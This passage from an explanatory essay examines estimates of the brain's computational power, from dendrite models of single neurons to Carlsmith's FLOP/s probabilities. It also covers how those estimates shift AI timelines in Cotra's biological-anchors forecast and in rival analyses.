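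The increase is less dramatic in absolute terms. With 1e11 neurons, 100 subunits per neuron would require about 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, and reaching 1e18 would require 1,000 per neuron. Several experts Carlsmith consulted thought a handful per neuron would be enough. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina at Stanford, recalled an estimate of about five. A program might also skip subunits that have received no recent input, though NMDA currents last long enough that a branch can stay active for some time after the last spike it receives.

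Barak Pearlmutter was sympathetic to the argument. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, he expected the compute for firing decisions to be "in the noise" beside the compute for synapses, because there are far fewer neurons than synapses. That comparison, too, depends on how often a model updates its neurons. The Branch-ELM provides some experimental support for the tree. It can replace 1,278 inputs with a few dozen branch sums without losing accuracy, if it groups inputs that are neighbours on the real cell's dendrites. When Spieler and colleagues broke up that arrangement, the predictions got worse. But the small network that receives the sums can mix all of them freely, which separate branches of a tree cannot do. The result therefore supports simple addition within branches more than Amodei's limit.

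### Whether the target was realistic

All these networks imitate a computer model of a neuron, and that model may be too simple. Shaul Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford, raises this problem in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* (2019). A neuron can have a few dozen of some 200 to 300 types of ion channel, spread unevenly over its surface, and researchers have few good ways to measure where they are. Druckmann considers calcium the worst omission. In a real cell it moves around and affects other channels, while most models reduce it to a concentration that rises and falls with the current. Adding NMDA currents increased the replacement network to seven layers, and other missing features could add many more. Druckmann says ten layers might be manageable but 500 would not be, and nobody knows how many are needed.

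He also thinks random input makes a neuron look simpler than it is. Dendritic nonlinearities are strongest when inputs arrive close together in both time and place. There is evidence that inputs cluster this way in living brains, but random spikes rarely do. The objection applies to the compact ELM models as much as to the seven-layer network, because they learned from the same random data. The published abstract, which *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* reproduces, partly answers it by reporting that the deep network also predicted the cell well on inputs very unlike those it was trained on. There is other evidence against the objection. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) simulated a different pyramidal cell in detail, with input patterns like those in a living brain. They could predict its voltage with more than 90 percent accuracy by adding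 up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function. Voltage is easier to predict than exact spike times, but if clustered inputs routinely set off elaborate dendritic processing, such a simple formula should have done worse.

Druckmann doubts the evidence for simple models, but he does not conclude that matching the brain will take detailed ones. He would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence included much biophysical detail, and expects them to look more like giant networks of simple artificial neurons. He says neuroscientists largely gave up detailed modelling of single cells because they could not get the data, not because anyone had shown that the details average out. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) treats the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved. It proposes to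 answer this question in worms, young zebrafish and flies by measuring wiring, activity and molecules in the same animal and testing which of them a model can do without. For simulations of mammalian brains, it names memory and the speed of connections between processors as the main hardware limits now, ahead of raw processing power.

The neuron Beniaguev modeled was also a rat's, and human neurons appear to be more complex. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 study in which Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Beniaguev, Segev and London, compared models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. They simulated each cell 12,000 times for 10 seconds with random input, then trained the same three-layer network to predict its spikes. The worse the network did, the higher the cell scored for complexity. Human cells scored significantly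 higher than rat cells. The total surface area of a cell's dendrites best predicted its score, and giving the cell models human-like NMDA receptors raised their scores further.

The score measures how badly one particular network fails, so it does not convert into FLOP/s, and the researchers acknowledge that a different network would give different numbers. The anatomy suggests a modest difference in compute between human and rodent neurons. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have on average 11.6 millimetres of dendrite in humans and 5.5 in rodents. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a modelled human cell from these layers can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, and a rat cell 14. If compute is proportional to the number of independent spikes,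 a human neuron needs about twice as much as a rat's. A human cell may also have 10,000 synapses or more, many times the number of inputs in Beniaguev's model. The larger number would matter most for programs that update every synapse at every step.

### From predicting a neuron to using one

A network may need seven layers to predict a neuron even if the neuron cannot do what seven-layer networks do. Beniaguev and his co-authors therefore proposed testing this directly by teaching a real layer 5 neuron a task the network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano told Open Philanthropy that he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

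Earlier attempts with simulated cells gave mixed results. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev used a classic learning rule for artificial neurons to train a detailed model of a layer 5 cell to tell input patterns apart. It did about as well as a single artificial neuron, so its dendrites gave it no clear advantage. In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) derived a rule from the physics of how voltage spreads through dendrites. A simulated neuron using this rule could learn, just by adjusting its synapses, computations usually attributed to networks.

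The Hebrew University preprint *What can a neuron compute* (2026) trains a deep network to copy a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell, then uses the copy to work out how to change the strength and dendritic position of the cell's synapses. The cell model learned to classify natural images and sounds, and did this much better than an integrate-and-fire neuron could. It also learned to report whether the number of active inputs among ten was odd or even (10-bit parity). Its performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the NMDA currents or collapsed the dendrites. The results come from simulation and rely on a training method that real neurons are unlikely to use, but they are good evidence that a point neuron model leaves out abilities that a cortical cell could have.

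These abilities do not require anything like 2e10 FLOP/s, however. A computer can find the parity of 10 bits with nine exclusive-or (XOR) operations. Each XOR checks whether exactly one of two inputs is active, and it is among the least demanding operations for a digital computer. A single artificial neuron famously cannot compute XOR, but researchers keep finding ways in which a real one might. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) describes a model neuron that fires when its input is moderate but falls silent when the input is so strong that its voltage gets stuck at a high level.

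Image recognition takes more computation, but still little. A conventional network with one hidden layer of 100 units can recognise handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images with about 80,000 multiply-adds per image. At 10 images a second, that is 1.6 million FLOP/s, which is less than a ten-thousandth of what the seven-layer network uses to predict the rat cell and close to the 1 million FLOP/s per neuron in Carlsmith's high estimate. Neurons may have more demanding abilities that nobody has yet thought to test, but so far the large estimates come from predicting what a neuron will do, and the tasks that simulated neurons have learned need far less computation.

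## Carlsmith's verdict and the effect on biological-anchors timelines

Carlsmith estimated a neuron's compute in 2020, before anyone had found the compact replacements for the seven-layer network. He wrote that dendrites were probably the largest uncertainty about firing decisions, the step in which a neuron turns its inputs into spikes. How much compute that step takes depends on which model of the neuron is good enough.

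| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per update | Time step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 | 1 ms | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1e17 |
| Detailed model of a branching cell, simulated directly | 1e10 | 1 ms | 1e24, very roughly |

Carlsmith treats Izhikevich's model as a decent default and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require. Izhikevich argues that his two equations behave like a class of Hodgkin-Huxley models, and they need about a hundredth of the compute. Simple models have also predicted the behavior of some real cells well. In 2007 Song and colleagues predicted spikes in a rat's hippocampus during a memory task, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95 percent accuracy. Many other successes are weaker evidence because the experimenters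 injected current into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

Artificial neural networks also influence Carlsmith's view. Their units apply very simple nonlinear functions, and engineers can often swap one function for another, yet the networks can still perform complex tasks. Simple units are therefore enough for some such tasks, though biological neurons may work differently.

Learning is another of Carlsmith's largest uncertainties. Under the classic rules, a synapse changes according to the activity of the two cells it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute of running the network. A model by Benna and Fusi, which gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30. Carlsmith's allowance of up to 100 FLOPs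 per spike covers all of these. It might not be enough if, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him, the brain also learns by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

### Too low or too high

Besides the analog-computation objection, Carlsmith gives many other reasons why his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s could be too low. Evolution may have exploited every mechanism that could make the brain compute better. Better instruments may reveal more complicated processing than neuroscientists can now observe. Several experts also told him that biologists have often been too optimistic about modelling.

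Carlsmith argues that the many routes to a higher figure are correlated. If synapses perform elaborate computations that no simple model captures, dendrites probably do too, and experts who favour simple models of one mechanism tend to favour them for the others. The chance that at least one route is right is therefore lower than it would be if they were independent. If one is right, though, several probably are, and the true figure could then be far above his range.

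Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower figures stronger. One is redundancy. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that about 10 variables describe most of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that could track those variables instead of the neurons might need much less than 1e13 FLOP/s. Another reason is that evolution worked under constraints that engineers can avoid. The brain has to fit in a skull, run on little energy, grow from a small genome and use slow, unreliable parts, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. The V100's useful output is also low relative to its transistor count, which is a further reason to favor lower figures for the brain.

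None of these reasons is conclusive. Neural activity may look simple partly because animals do simple things in laboratories. Carlsmith's preference also reflects the question he asks, since it is easier to show that a given amount of compute is enough than that a smaller amount would fail. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better builder might need fewer.

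His other methods give mixed support. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina's edge and motion detection with about 1e9 calculations a second, which scales up to between 1e12 and 1e15 for the whole brain. The corresponding estimates based on neural networks that predict retinal cells' spikes range from 1e16 to 1e20. As with dendrites, predicting what the cells do seems to take far more compute than performing their function, although Moravec's estimate leaves out much of what the retina does.

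Carlsmith also scales up from an image classifier that can process 10 images a second on about 1e10 FLOP/s. He gets between 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s for the brain, depending on how much of the visual cortex's work he assumes the classifier does and how much larger it would have to be to match human vision. He describes the thousandfold correction behind the top figure as "basically just pulled out of thin air," so the estimate's agreement with his main range is only weak support for that range.

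Comparing communication speeds suggests a low figure. Paul Christiano roughly estimates that the V100 moves data 10 to 300 times faster than the brain does. If the two are similarly balanced between moving data and computing, the brain needs no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. But storing the strengths of all the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together supply 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the communication comparison little weight.

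### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required below 10 percent. In an appendix, he gives more detailed probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed by a narrower class of models that perform the brain's tasks with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

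| FLOP/s required | Probability | What would put the figure here |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% | Less than one FLOP per spike at a synapse, or very low firing rates |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% | The simple synapse count, with little extra for dendrites or learning |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% | More complicated synapses, learning or firing decisions |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% | Large networks for each neuron, or synapses that need constant updating |
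| Above 1e21 | 5% | Analog physics or biochemistry that is very hard to reproduce, or a basic mistake |

Carlsmith therefore gives a 25 percent chance to figures above his main range, and most of the arguments for such figures are versions of the analog-computation objection. The compact ELM models have since weakened the case that replacing each neuron takes a large network, but even the one that needs the least compute would put the cortex above his main range. But an AI system doesn't have to copy every neuron and synapse, so the probabilities for AI should put more weight on low figures than the table does.

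Carlsmith warns that these numbers are not robust and that they kept shifting even late in the project. He consulted experts who were willing to discuss the subject, often recommended by another expert, so they were not a representative sample. He thinks this selection plausibly favoured those who expect lower figures. This is a reason to give the upper rows somewhat more weight, though nobody has measured how much.

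### How the figure enters Cotra's forecast

Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate for a forecast by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford it. The blog Cold Takes defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future."

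Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 1e10 FLOPs to classify an image, but took about 1e19 to train. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's. She multiplies it by 10 to allow for the state of AI architectures in 2020, so her transformative model runs on about 1e16 FLOPs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. Her formula for training is:

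Training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOPs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted in training, and K × P^α is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires. Cotra puts α at about 0.8 and assumes about one parameter for every 30 FLOPs per subjective second, which gives 3e14 parameters. Training computation therefore grows as F^1.8, so a tenfold increase in the brain estimate multiplies it by 63 and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 250,000.

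The formula gives four of her six biological anchors. The three neural network anchors differ in horizon length. The genome anchor instead takes its parameter count from the size of the genome, so its training computation grows only in proportion to F. All six anchors depend on the brain figure, but to different degrees.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher brain figure |
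|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by a brain as it grows up | 5% | 10-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula, with seconds or minutes per data point | 20% | 63-fold |
| Genome | Formula, with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula, with hours or days | 30% | 63-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | Formula, with months or years | 15% | 63-fold |
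| Evolution | Computation by all our ancestors' nervous systems | 10% | 10-fold, if simpler animals' neurons were underestimated equally |
| None of these is enough | | 10% | |

The objection also affects how plausible the anchors are. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6e23 FLOPs in its first 20 years. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23. Cotra reasons that if so little compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, so she gives the lifetime anchor less weight. If the brain figure were a thousand times higher, the anchor would rise to 6e26 and this argument against it would be much weaker. Her other reason for doubting the anchor, that AI systems need many more examples than people do, would remain.

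### From FLOPs to years

A higher requirement delays the forecast by the time it takes for the extra computation to become affordable. Cotra's model combines falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets, and her median date for affordable transformative AI is 2052. Her weights put the median requirement near the medium-horizon anchor, at roughly 1e34 FLOPs with 2020 methods. Reaching that from AlphaStar's 1e23 means growing by 11 orders of magnitude in about 32 years, or doubling every 10 or 11 months, counting better algorithms as extra compute. At this average pace, the delays for her neural network anchors would be as follows.

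| Increase in brain FLOP/s | Delay if parameters grow in proportion | Delay if parameters stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 16 years | 9 years |

These delays are rough, and probably too short for a date as late as the 2050s. Spending on a single training run cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, so the pace should slow. At one doubling every two years, the delays with proportional parameters would be about 12 and 36 years.

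The right-hand column may fit the objection better, because the objection mostly concerns how much computation each synapse or dendrite performs rather than how many things the brain has to learn. Cotra's rule would turn a thousandfold increase in compute into 3e17 parameters, hundreds of times the number of synapses in the brain. If synaptic weights hold most of what the brain learns, a faithful model needs more FLOPs per parameter rather than more parameters. Cotra notes that some architectures already do more computation per parameter than others, and expects researchers to favour such designs because models with fewer parameters need less data. But if Kording is right that the brain also learns by adjusting ion channels, the number of parameters could still grow.

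The horizon length matters more than either column. Cotra calls it her largest uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Going from a second to a year multiplies the training computation by about 30 million, which is over 100 times the multiplier her own rule gives for a thousandfold increase in the brain figure.

Cotra also allows for the objection directly. She lists the possibility that "the human brain is much more powerful than we think" as one reason even the long-horizon anchor might be too low. She sees no strong reason to be confident of that, and gives an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, would be enough. Adding the table's full delay to her forecast would therefore count some of the same uncertainty twice.

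### Opposite lessons

High estimates of brain compute have supported much longer timelines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiply the probabilities of 10 steps to get a 0.4 percent chance. Their bar for "transformative AGI" is high, since it must perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The step they rate least likely, at 16 percent, is that the cost of running such a system falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent. They estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, and give an 80 percent chance that AGI needs an amount of compute within four orders of magnitude of that. They also judge computer hardware to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect it to improve by at most two orders of magnitude within 15 years.

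Their brain figure is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's median. If the brain performs only 1e15 FLOP/s, the gap of five orders of magnitude in efficiency disappears, so this step rests almost entirely on a figure near the top of what Carlsmith considers plausible. Their conclusion depends on it much less, because making the step certain would raise their total probability only to 2.5 percent. Lower compute needs would also make it easier to produce enough chips and power, which they consider 46 percent likely. Making that step certain too would raise the total only to about 5 percent. The rest of their pessimism comes from steps such as inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding war and regulation.

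Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that the brain's compute is weak evidence of when AI will arrive. He reasoned that evolution and engineers build in different ways, so their products need not use similar amounts of computation. If he is right, the analog-computation objection could be correct about the brain without changing the timeline.

*Bio Anchors*, an archive page of Scott Alexander's writing on the dispute, includes a challenge to the idea that more compute can make up for older algorithms. The challenge is to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but only the techniques of 2006. That factor corresponds to the compute requirement halving three or four times, which is plausible for the decade between 2006 and AlphaGo. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways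 of training deep networks, and it is hard to believe that a somewhat larger computer would have made up for that.

The example is a good reason to distrust any exact conversion of FLOPs into years, including the delays above, but the brain figure can still be useful. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still values it. He uses it to set limits on when AI might arrive, as the title of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates. A higher brain figure would push back the date by which compute should be plentiful enough, but AI could still arrive sooner by a route that needs less compute.

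AI systems offer a more direct test. In 2020, Cotra described language models that suggested the next piece of code as a programmer typed, and models now write whole programs. Companies rarely disclose the size of their best models, but a model that uses 1e12 parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) would perform about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At 100 tokens a second, that would be 2e14 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range and 500,000 times below 1e20.

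If a model of that size can do a job, the job does not require 1e20 FLOP/s, however much computation a person's dendrites perform while doing it. This evidence covers only what such models can do, which is mostly work with text and code. It does not show how much compute is needed to control a body as well as a person does, or to learn from years of experience as people do.
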